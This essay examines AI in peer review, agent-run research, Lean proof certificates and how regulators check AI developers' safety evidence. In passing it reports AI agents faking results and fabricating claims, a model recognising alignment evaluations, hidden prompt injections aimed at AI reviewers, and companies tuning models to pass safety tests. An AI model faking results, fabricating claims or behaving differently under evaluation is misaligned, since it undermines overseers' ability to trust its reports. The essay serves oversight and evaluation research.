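One published example shows how a helpful tool can increase demands on authors. A reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a language model. The tool pointed out that the paper already reported results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked instead about Llama 3 with a particular dataset, which would require another experiment.

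### Letting reviewers use AI

Kim and colleagues tested two policies on reviewers' use of AI at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the paper. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the conference randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy.

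Acceptance rates were 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the senior reviewers who supervised the process rated them slightly higher. Adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage. A second comparison used 940 papers that each had reviewers randomly assigned to both policies. Scores under the two policies again matched, with a margin of error of about 0.07 points.

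Many reviewers ignored the rules, so the result doesn't show that AI has no effect on judgement. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. The Pangram detector classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written when reviewers were randomly assigned to the ban, and 35% when they were allowed to use AI. If AI raised a reviewer's score by 0.3 points, a gap in use of 13 percentage points would change the average score by only 0.04 points, which the experiment couldn't have detected.

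Reviewers can also make different choices and still produce equal averages. If AI led them to accept ten weak papers they would have rejected and reject ten strong ones they would have accepted, the acceptance rate would stay the same. Reviewers who used AI generally reported that it saved them time, which is the most important effect for reducing overload, but the experiment didn't measure their hours.

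### Reviews written by AI

At AAAI, every paper in full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI review gave no score and did not replace any human reviewer. The system examined each paper in five stages, during which it could run code and search the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

The organisers received 5,834 survey responses about the AI and human reviews. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't.

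People chose whether to respond. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers, perhaps partly because the AI reviews made no recommendation and so never recommended rejection. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors rated reviews that recommended rejecting their paper 1.4 points lower, on a seven-point scale, than reviews that recommended accepting it.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers into which a language model had inserted 783 errors. The table compares the system with a language model prompted once to write a review.

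| Kind of planted error | Found by a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| How the paper defines its problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluation of the results | 52% | 75% |
| Technical correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance compared with earlier work | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The system did best on claims it could test, for instance by running code. It did worst on significance, where the specialised stage found 53% of the errors but the final review mentioned only 45%. Survey respondents also complained that AI reviews often misjudged how new or important a paper was.

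These figures leave out false alarms. *Certification under Cheap Generation* describes a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts and 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so an editor could learn almost nothing from an objection. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a tool flags 64 of them along with a fifth of the sound papers. An expert then has 244 alarms to check, which takes 122 hours at half an hour each. Giving every paper a ten-hour review would take 10,000 hours. But the tool misses 36 flawed papers, and nobody has yet judged which of the sound papers matter.

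Some leading economics journals are trying an AI review tool called Refine. One of its creators says it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). The creator has an incentive to report a high number, and a "problem" could be anything from a mislabelled variable to a false theorem.

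### Telling strong papers from weak ones

An institution can make better use of such tools if it judges a paper's soundness separately from its importance. McGargill and colleagues (2026) piloted a process in which reviewers scored quality and impact separately. *Certification under Cheap Generation* reports that the quality scores were more consistent across reviewers. This suggests that fewer reviewers, or a machine, could assess quality while a larger panel discusses impact. Consistent scores can still be wrong, however, because several reviewers can miss the same flaw.

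Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, had four AI models judge the overall merit of 1,000 recent papers from 100 ranked economics journals, 100 papers from unranked journals and 120 papers written by AI. They removed author and journal names, and had each model rate each paper three times on a six-point scale for publication in a top journal. All four models tended to give higher ratings to papers from higher-ranked journals. Papers from unranked journals scored about 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than those from the top 25.

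When Gemma, a Google model, was given only 1% of a paper's text, its ratings hardly varied with journal rank, but they did when it was given half or more. This suggests that the models' ratings didn't depend only on a polished opening. But every human-written paper in the test had been published, so the result doesn't show how well AI would sort the much weaker papers that journals reject. Journal rank is also only a rough measure of a paper's quality.

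The models applied different standards. Meta's LLaMA gave an average rating of 5.72 out of 6, and an editor at a top journal who followed its ratings would accept nearly every paper with trivial changes. Gemma and GPT-4o mini averaged about 3.7. LLaMA also distinguished least between strong and weak papers, which limits how much an editor could correct for its generosity by ranking papers instead of using the raw scores. All four models are far weaker than current ones.

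In a later study, Newton and Riddiough (2026) tested AI referees on finance papers. According to Fourie, they also found that the AI referees could usefully separate strong papers from weak ones, but, unlike in the earlier study, the scores were too conservative for the best papers. This matters little to an editor who uses AI to identify the weakest third, but a funder looking for the best 5% of proposals could miss some of them, since outstanding proposals may score about the same as good ones.

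*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 Pro with paid experts who had evaluated working papers in economics and social science. A February version, which Pacchiardi and Zhang (2026) co-wrote, covered six models. On several criteria, the best models often agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. Such a comparison can show little more than this, because when two experts give a paper very different ratings, a model can't match both, and nobody knows which expert was right.

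#### Famous names

Pataranutaporn and his colleagues also tested whether the models favoured well-known authors. They made 27 versions of each of 330 papers, attributing them to different people or institutions or to nobody. At least three of the four models rated versions with a top male economist's name or an elite university higher than the anonymous version.

Newton and Riddiough found that affiliation made little difference to their AI referees. The two studies used different papers and tests, so it isn't clear whether better models explain the difference in results. A journal can avoid the problem by removing names before the software reads the paper, although a model might recognise a preprint it saw in training.

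Human reviewers also favor prominent authors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment with a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the junior researcher's name.

AI triage can also fail by never rejecting anything, in which case it saves referees no time, even if its scores are fair. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of how author identity affects AI reviewers, the AI editor rejected no physical or social science papers before review.

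### Reviewers who rely on the tool

So far, reviewers seem fairly independent of AI review tools, despite the common objection that busy reviewers will adopt a tool's opinion instead of forming their own. Of the reviewers and other committee members who answered the AAAI survey, 14% said the AI review had changed their evaluation and 56% said it hadn't. ICLR reviewers adopted about 18% of the tool's suggestions. But people don't always notice what has influenced them, and neither tool recommended a decision, which would be easier to copy than a list of technical comments.

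Reviewers might also rely on the software to find errors. Suppose a reviewer finds 40% of errors and a tool independently finds 60%. Together they find 76%. If the reviewer stops looking for errors because the tool does it, the total falls to 60%. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, notes that withholding the AI report until reviewers have submitted theirs doesn't fully solve this, because reviewers who know what the AI will check can change what they investigate. This could improve reviews if they spend the time assessing significance instead.

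Gans suggests that journals randomly vary which reviewers receive the AI report and compare how much reviewers disagree with and without it. Journals can do this without knowing how good the papers are. A large drop in disagreement would show that the report influences reviewers, but not whether they learned from it or copied it.

### Submissions written for the tool

Authors can adapt to an AI reviewer once they know how it behaves. Wang and colleagues describe manuscripts that contain hidden instructions to AI reviewers. This tactic is crude, and Newton and Riddiough found that it had little effect on their AI referees. An editor can also remove hidden text before the software reads the paper.

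It's harder to stop authors from running the same tool before they submit and revising the paper until it passes. Suppose 100 papers have one error each, and the tool finds 64 of the errors. If the authors correct those 64, the journal receives better papers, and its own copy of the tool flags little. If they instead reword the papers until the warnings disappear, all 100 errors remain and the tool passes every paper. Controlled studies in Wang's survey show that authors can improve an AI reviewer's verdict without improving the evidence. Tests on papers written before the tool existed can therefore overstate its reliability.

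A journal could keep its prompts secret or change them regularly, but honest authors would then find it harder to know the standard. Checks against something outside the text are more robust. For example, if the journal runs a computer program, rewording a claim about the program doesn't change the result.

### Shared blind spots

Similar models may make similar mistakes, which can limit how much a second AI reviewer adds. Two tools that each miss 36% of errors would together miss about 13% if their misses were independent, but still 36% if they missed the same errors. An AI reviewer can also add less when a similar model wrote the paper.

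The economics experiment offers some evidence that AI models have similar tastes. GPT-4o mini rated AI-written papers about half a point higher than papers from the top 25 journals, after a large adjustment for length, since the AI papers were about a tenth as long. It was also the best of the four at recognising that AI had written them, so spotting AI text and judging a paper's merit seem to be separate skills. Among the AI-written papers, nearly all the models rated Claude's highest. Choosing a reviewer from a different company may therefore not be enough to avoid shared tastes, although Claude's papers may simply have been better.

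### Who answers for a mistake

ICML's policy makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whatever tools they use, and lets the conference discipline them for invented content. To enforce its ban on AI, ICML hid instructions in the papers telling language models to include two particular phrases. The conference found both phrases in reviews by 398 people who were also authors, and rejected 497 of their papers. The method produces almost no false accusations, but it flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, far below the share of reviewers who admitted breaking it.

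Punishing reviewers for pasting a paper into a chatbot is easier than holding them responsible for bad judgement. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the ICLR feedback, and found benefits as well as tensions, including over responsibility. Making a named person responsible for a decision also achieves little if that person has no time to examine it. An editor who must approve 100 AI rejections in an hour has 36 seconds for each. The journal could instead let rejected authors ask for a human review, and it could publish how often these reviews overturn the AI rejections.

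### Courts and drug agencies

Most of these experiments compare AI with other reviewers, a journal ranking or errors that researchers planted. They don't show how often a court using AI would decide a case wrongly, or how often a drug agency using it would miss a dangerous side effect. A conference paper is also much shorter than a drug application, and few authors could spend millions of dollars learning to satisfy a particular tool. A wrongly rejected paper can go to another journal, but a tenant who wrongly loses an eviction case may be homeless before an appeal is heard.

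The findings about people probably carry over better. There's no obvious reason a judge or drug reviewer would be immune to fluent writing, especially on a quick first reading. A court also has to hear both sides and explain its decision, so it can't rely on an AI summary instead of considering the case, even if the summary is usually right.

An agency can run its own experiments on closed files. The FDA could insert errors into old applications, such as omitting a group of patients who dropped out of a trial, and randomly assign reviewers to work with or without its AI tool, Elsa. It could then count the errors found, the false alarms and the hours spent. Planted errors are a better test than old applications for drugs that later proved dangerous, because a language model's training data may already cover those drugs. Courts could test clerks the same way on closed cases, by inserting citations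 to real judgments that don't support the argument. A patent office can also vary examiners' tools on live applications and compare the results with decisions in Europe and Japan, a comparison Frakes and Wasserman used to study examiners' time.

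## AI-run research and the safety evidence of AI developers

AI referees did best on claims they could test by running code. In 2026 Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues had AI agents do both the research and the refereeing. Maier (2026) gives the fullest account of their preprint in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

### Research by 936 agents

The people running 35 laboratories chose research topics and budgets for 936 agents and left the coding, debugging and editing to them. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. In twelve weeks, the agents produced 936 studies with code and data, and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files. Most of the experiments trained or probed small language models, so anyone with a computer could repeat them. This is a favourable case because the experiments required no patients or cell cultures.

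The agents were fairly honest about what they found. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims. Only 22.6% of all studies reported that their main hypothesis held up. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The papers therefore reported their output correctly, although the experiments could still have been badly designed.

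Ahmad and colleagues also compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints from the same months, without telling the raters which papers were by agents. On a ten-point scale, the agents' papers scored about 2 points higher for rigour and for matching claims to evidence, and 1.27 higher for reproducibility. Human papers scored 0.39 higher for novelty and 0.30 higher for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) accordingly describes the agents' research as more rigorous than people's.

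That description is too generous. The whole advantage came from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. In addition, both raters were Gemini models that saw only the text. Elsewhere in the same project, all 21 text-only AI judges failed a simple test with scrambled words, so a high rigour score from such a judge is weak evidence that a paper is rigorous.

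The evidence on new ideas is better. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without losing old ones. Of 166 human papers on it at major conferences, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. A proposed fix beat the best existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because the human papers had already been selected by the conferences, while the agent studies had not been through any selection.

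### Referees who ran the code

One laboratory founded a journal whose AI referees wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than 4 cents each. Its text-only referees objected to corrected drafts almost as often as to flawed ones. Maier explains that the corrected drafts disclosed the weakness, and the referees then objected to what was disclosed. In the words of the journal's AI editor, the referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so authors gain almost nothing by being honest with them about weaknesses.

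Reading the code worked much better. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the editor read the code of three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program, for example, had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own paper and found that the test answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

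A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An editor who relied on these labels would have acted on 79 criticisms that didn't overturn the conclusion and ignored 24 that did. Running the scripts showed which criticisms did so without an expert spending an afternoon on each.

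A journal that wants more evidence would therefore do better to ask for code and data it can run than for ten more pages of analysis, because this adds more to the computer's work than to the referee's. But running the code can miss errors of interpretation, where the numbers match the files but the agents misunderstand what they mean. Of 552 abstracts reporting that an effect was not statistically significant, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded server and described the result as a "collapse" in the system they were studying.

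Other tests of agent-run research have had mixed results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 10 of 37 manuscripts from autonomous systems passed an automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims among those 10. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no such misrepresentation in two case studies, after researchers read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all the code they had committed. The agents started with marketable claims and dropped them when the results were negative. However, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, so an editor would have rejected them without review. Two case studies can't show how often agents behave this well, but they do show that a formatting check can exclude honest work, even when only the logs could confirm that it was honest.

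### What checking costs scientists

Scientists who use AI in their research already spend some of the time it saves them checking its output. In a survey for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), 637 scientists in Britain and the United States reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of that time checking AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

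The survey also found that 41% of the scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% had a shrinking one. For 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running experiments. A laboratory that can test 10 hypotheses a month but thinks of 30 will have 240 untested ones after a year. This does no harm if the scientists can pick out the best, but they face the same problem as an editor with too many papers. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the survey didn't measure whether the hypotheses were good. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

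These are self-reports from online panels, which may include too many enthusiastic users, and Google, which sells AI, led the study. The hours saved are also hard to interpret because, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) points out, the easiest way to save time is not to check. Its model shows how much skipping checks can distort the figures. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes on average to find an error when there is one. The best policy is to keep looking until a remaining error is too unlikely to be worth more time. An expert who follows this policy lets through the same share of errors however good the AI is, until the AI is good enough to need no checking. If the AI starts making half as many errors, the expert saves only about 14 minutes per task.

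Now suppose the expert thinks errors are *m* times rarer than they are. With κ as the average time needed to find an error, the net loss is

κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*)

minutes. At *m* = 3, the expert stops 22 minutes early and feels more productive, but the additional errors cost the equivalent of 40 minutes, for a net loss of 18. A survey would record this as time saved.

Chat logs avoid some of the problems of self-reports. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed greater expertise. This suggests that they check more carefully where mistakes are harder to see, which is encouraging. The logs don't show whether they checked the output from the other two-thirds,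 because a check done in the laboratory would not appear in the chat.

### What a proof certificate leaves to people

Mathematicians can hand over much more of the checking to software. To use Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks the steps. A referee who trusts the kernel can skip 50,000 lines of proof and read only the theorem and the definitions it uses.

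Those lines need careful reading because a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean, and the kernel will check whatever the author wrote. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and dividing a number by zero also gives 0. These conventions are convenient for programmers, but they differ from ordinary mathematics.

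In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a case that shows what can go wrong. The conjecture is that if a polynomial takes many yes-or-no inputs, always gives a value between 0 and 1, and varies enough, then at least one input must have a substantial influence on its value. One consequence is that an ordinary computer doesn't need exponentially more reads of the data than a quantum computer to answer a yes-or-no question on most random inputs.

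Mathematicians already knew a weaker version of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, in which the guaranteed influence may shrink exponentially as the polynomial's degree rises, whereas the conjecture allows it to shrink only much more slowly. If someone formalised the conjecture but let one constant depend on the degree, the Lean file would state the weaker, known result, and the kernel would still accept a proof of it. The actual proof has a Lean certificate, and Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that experts have also gone through the proof and understood it.

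Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that mathematicians have organised a project to extract a readable proof from a verified certificate that nobody yet understands. Torres also describes a gap between the theorem stated in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication and the version in its Lean file. A certificate may also cover only part of a paper. *Certification under Cheap Generation* comes with a Lean file for selected algebraic steps and clearly identifies the results that still depend on the written proofs. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" might assume that the file covered the whole paper.

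Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem matters. The importance of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was already clear, because researchers had wanted to know the answer for years. If an AI system proves 1,000 theorems a month that nobody asked for, and a mathematician needs an hour to read each statement and decide whether it is interesting, the journal still needs 1,000 hours of mathematicians' time each month.

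### What AI developers have to show

The evidence that an AI model is safe consists of test results, descriptions of safeguards and arguments about what the tests mean. It resembles a drug application more than a proof, because nobody can write "this AI model is safe" as a formal statement and have a proof checker such as Lean verify it. AI also plays a growing part in the research behind this evidence. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and an outsider would need the records of the work to recompute it.

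The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Developers of such models have additional duties, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Developers that sign the code write a safety framework and, before releasing a model, send the EU's AI Office a *model report*. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and how it tested and limited them. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Outside evaluators must also test the model, except in some cases, such as when the developer can't find qualified ones.

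The random samples are a good idea because they let an official check, without reading thousands of transcripts, whether a test measured what the report claims. They don't help much with rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one transcript out of 100, a random sample of five has a 95% chance of missing it.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and how far outsiders were involved in it. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three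 months. SB 53 doesn't require outside audits. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required them every year, but the governor vetoed it.

The summaries of internal use matter more as AI does more of the research, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it to the public. An overseer who received a summary every three months would have seen about two while Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose from under 1% to 26%.

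#### Longer reports and the people who read them

Developers also publish *system cards*, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. These documents have quickly become longer. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 had about 40 pages in March 2024, and its system card for Claude 4 had 120 in May 2025. Much of the added length is useful, since the system card covers tests that the earlier report doesn't mention.

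The length of safety reports alone is unlikely to overwhelm readers, because there are few developers. Suppose 20 companies each release five models a year, with a 200-page report on each. At three minutes a page, one official could read everything in 1,000 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. But a report that a model failed to help with a bioweapon doesn't establish that it can't, because the company may have used a weak prompt or given the model too little time. If each report describes 50 tests and an expert needs 40 hours to repeat one, repeating them all would take 200,000 hours a year, the full-time work of nearly 120 people.

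In 2025 the AI Office reported more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, and it has many tasks besides checking model reports. California's Office of Emergency Services spends most of its time on fires, floods and earthquakes. Overseers can therefore read the reports but have far too few staff to verify them. Asking developers for 80 tests instead of 50 would leave even more results unverified.

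### Rules that wait for cheap compliance

Safety rules cost companies money, and critics worry that early rules will slow useful work and favour large firms. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, argues that complying with many rules should get cheaper because AI systems can increasingly run safety tests, write reports and watch for incidents. Legislators could therefore pass a rule now that takes effect only when software can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. The paper calls this an *automatability trigger*.

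Its example is a law against exporting certain AI models without permission. The law would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and make it substantially easier for someone without advanced training to engineer a pathogen. At present, finding out whether a model does this takes a lot of work by human experts. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce finds that an automated test exists with these properties:

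- It wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless models and misses at most 1% of dangerous ones.
- It costs no more than $10,000 per model.
- Every company that the law covers can buy it on fair terms.
- It produces a summary that a person can easily check.

$10,000 is negligible compared with training costs of $10 million. This threshold limits what any company has to pay for compliance, whereas thresholds based on computing power only ensure that the companies paying are rich. It also gives software firms a reason to build the test, because they know they will have customers.

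The obvious risk is that dangerous models arrive before good enough tests for them. If a model can help a novice make a pathogen in 2027 and nobody has a good enough test until 2029, the law does nothing for two years. The paper acknowledges this and says the choice depends on whether legislators are more afraid of acting too early or too late. Waiting seems hard to defend for a risk as serious as a pathogen, since the company with the most dangerous model could also afford the experts.

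It could also be difficult to show that the test is accurate enough. To be 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the tester would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. There aren't 300 such models, and finding out that even one is dangerous takes the expensive human trials that the test is supposed to replace. The Secretary would probably have to accept weaker evidence.

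#### Learning to pass the test

When a safety test is cheap, a company can afford to keep modifying a dangerous model until a version passes. Suppose it makes 100 slightly different versions. If the test has a 1% chance of missing the danger in each version, independently of the others, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Suppose also that testing them all costs $1 million, a tenth of what the company spent on training. In practice the errors would be correlated, so blind repetition would be less effective. But a company that studies why versions fail can do better than chance, as authors can when they have a copy of the journal's AI referee.

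Practicing on the test can lead a company to remove the dangerous knowledge from its model, which is the purpose of the law. The regulator has to distinguish such a model from one that has only learned to refuse the test questions. It could record every run, count only the first, and keep some questions secret. The paper suggests that companies using approved compliance software should get fewer inspections or a presumption that they obeyed the law, and should lose this protection if they mislead the software. But fewer inspections would make it harder to find out which companies misled it, so the regulator would still need to inspect some of the software's users at random.

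A trigger based on cost might also prevent some rules from ever taking effect. According to the paper, software can't replace the physical security of a data centre, a compulsory six-month wait or the human part of some tests, so rules with these requirements would stay expensive to meet. If legislators made the trigger their standard method, they would get the rules that software can satisfy but not those that require collected evidence. The example partly avoids this by setting a standard of accuracy as well as a price.

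The proposal works best if regulators automate too, so that both compliance and checking take less work. If software cut the time needed to repeat a safety test from 40 hours to 4, the 200,000 hours would become 20,000, which about 12 people could handle. But a regulator who receives only a report can't use the software to repeat the test, because it would have nothing to run.

### Access, audits and replication

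More tests of the same kind may add little information, because models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Overseers could instead ask to use the model themselves, inspect the company's records, or have someone else repeat its experiments.

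Access to a model lets an evaluator run tests the company didn't. An expert with two weeks and a working copy can follow up a strange answer, while someone reading the system card can't. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand this access and run its own evaluations. Companies have good reasons to be careful, since a leaked model can't be recalled, but evaluators can work on the company's own computers. It is harder to find capable evaluators who don't depend on the company for their next contract.

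An audit can check a sample of a report's results. Suppose a report contains 50 results and ten of them are wrong. An auditor who picks five at random and traces each to the original files has a 69% chance of finding at least one error. If only one result is wrong, the chance falls to 10%, so these audits are better at catching widespread carelessness than one crucial false claim. The company still has to take more care with all 50 results because it doesn't know which five the auditor will choose.

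Replication takes the most work, but AI can now do a good deal of it. The scripts in Ahmad's experiment showed which of the referees' criticisms mattered, and they worked because the authors had deposited their code and data. An overseer with a right to the code and data from a developer's safety tests could run similar scripts, preferably using a model from another company, and give the surprising results to an expert. Torres mentions a participant in a protein design competition who found that a separate AI reviewer helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

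AI-run research could be easier to audit than research by people. A human scientist rarely writes down every failed attempt, while software can save every command an agent gives. But the company holds those records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a detailed record of a workflow may not describe what the agents actually ran, and that agents rarely check their reports against the record unless someone makes them.

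A developer could send the regulator a *cryptographic hash* of each day's logs, a short string of characters computed from the logs that would come out differently if anyone altered them. Months later, the regulator could ask for one day's logs and check that they still match the hash. The hash takes no time to read and reveals no trade secrets. It wouldn't show that a company had left an experiment out of the original logs, so inspectors would still need to compare the logs with a record the company can't easily edit, such as an outside data centre's bill for computing time.
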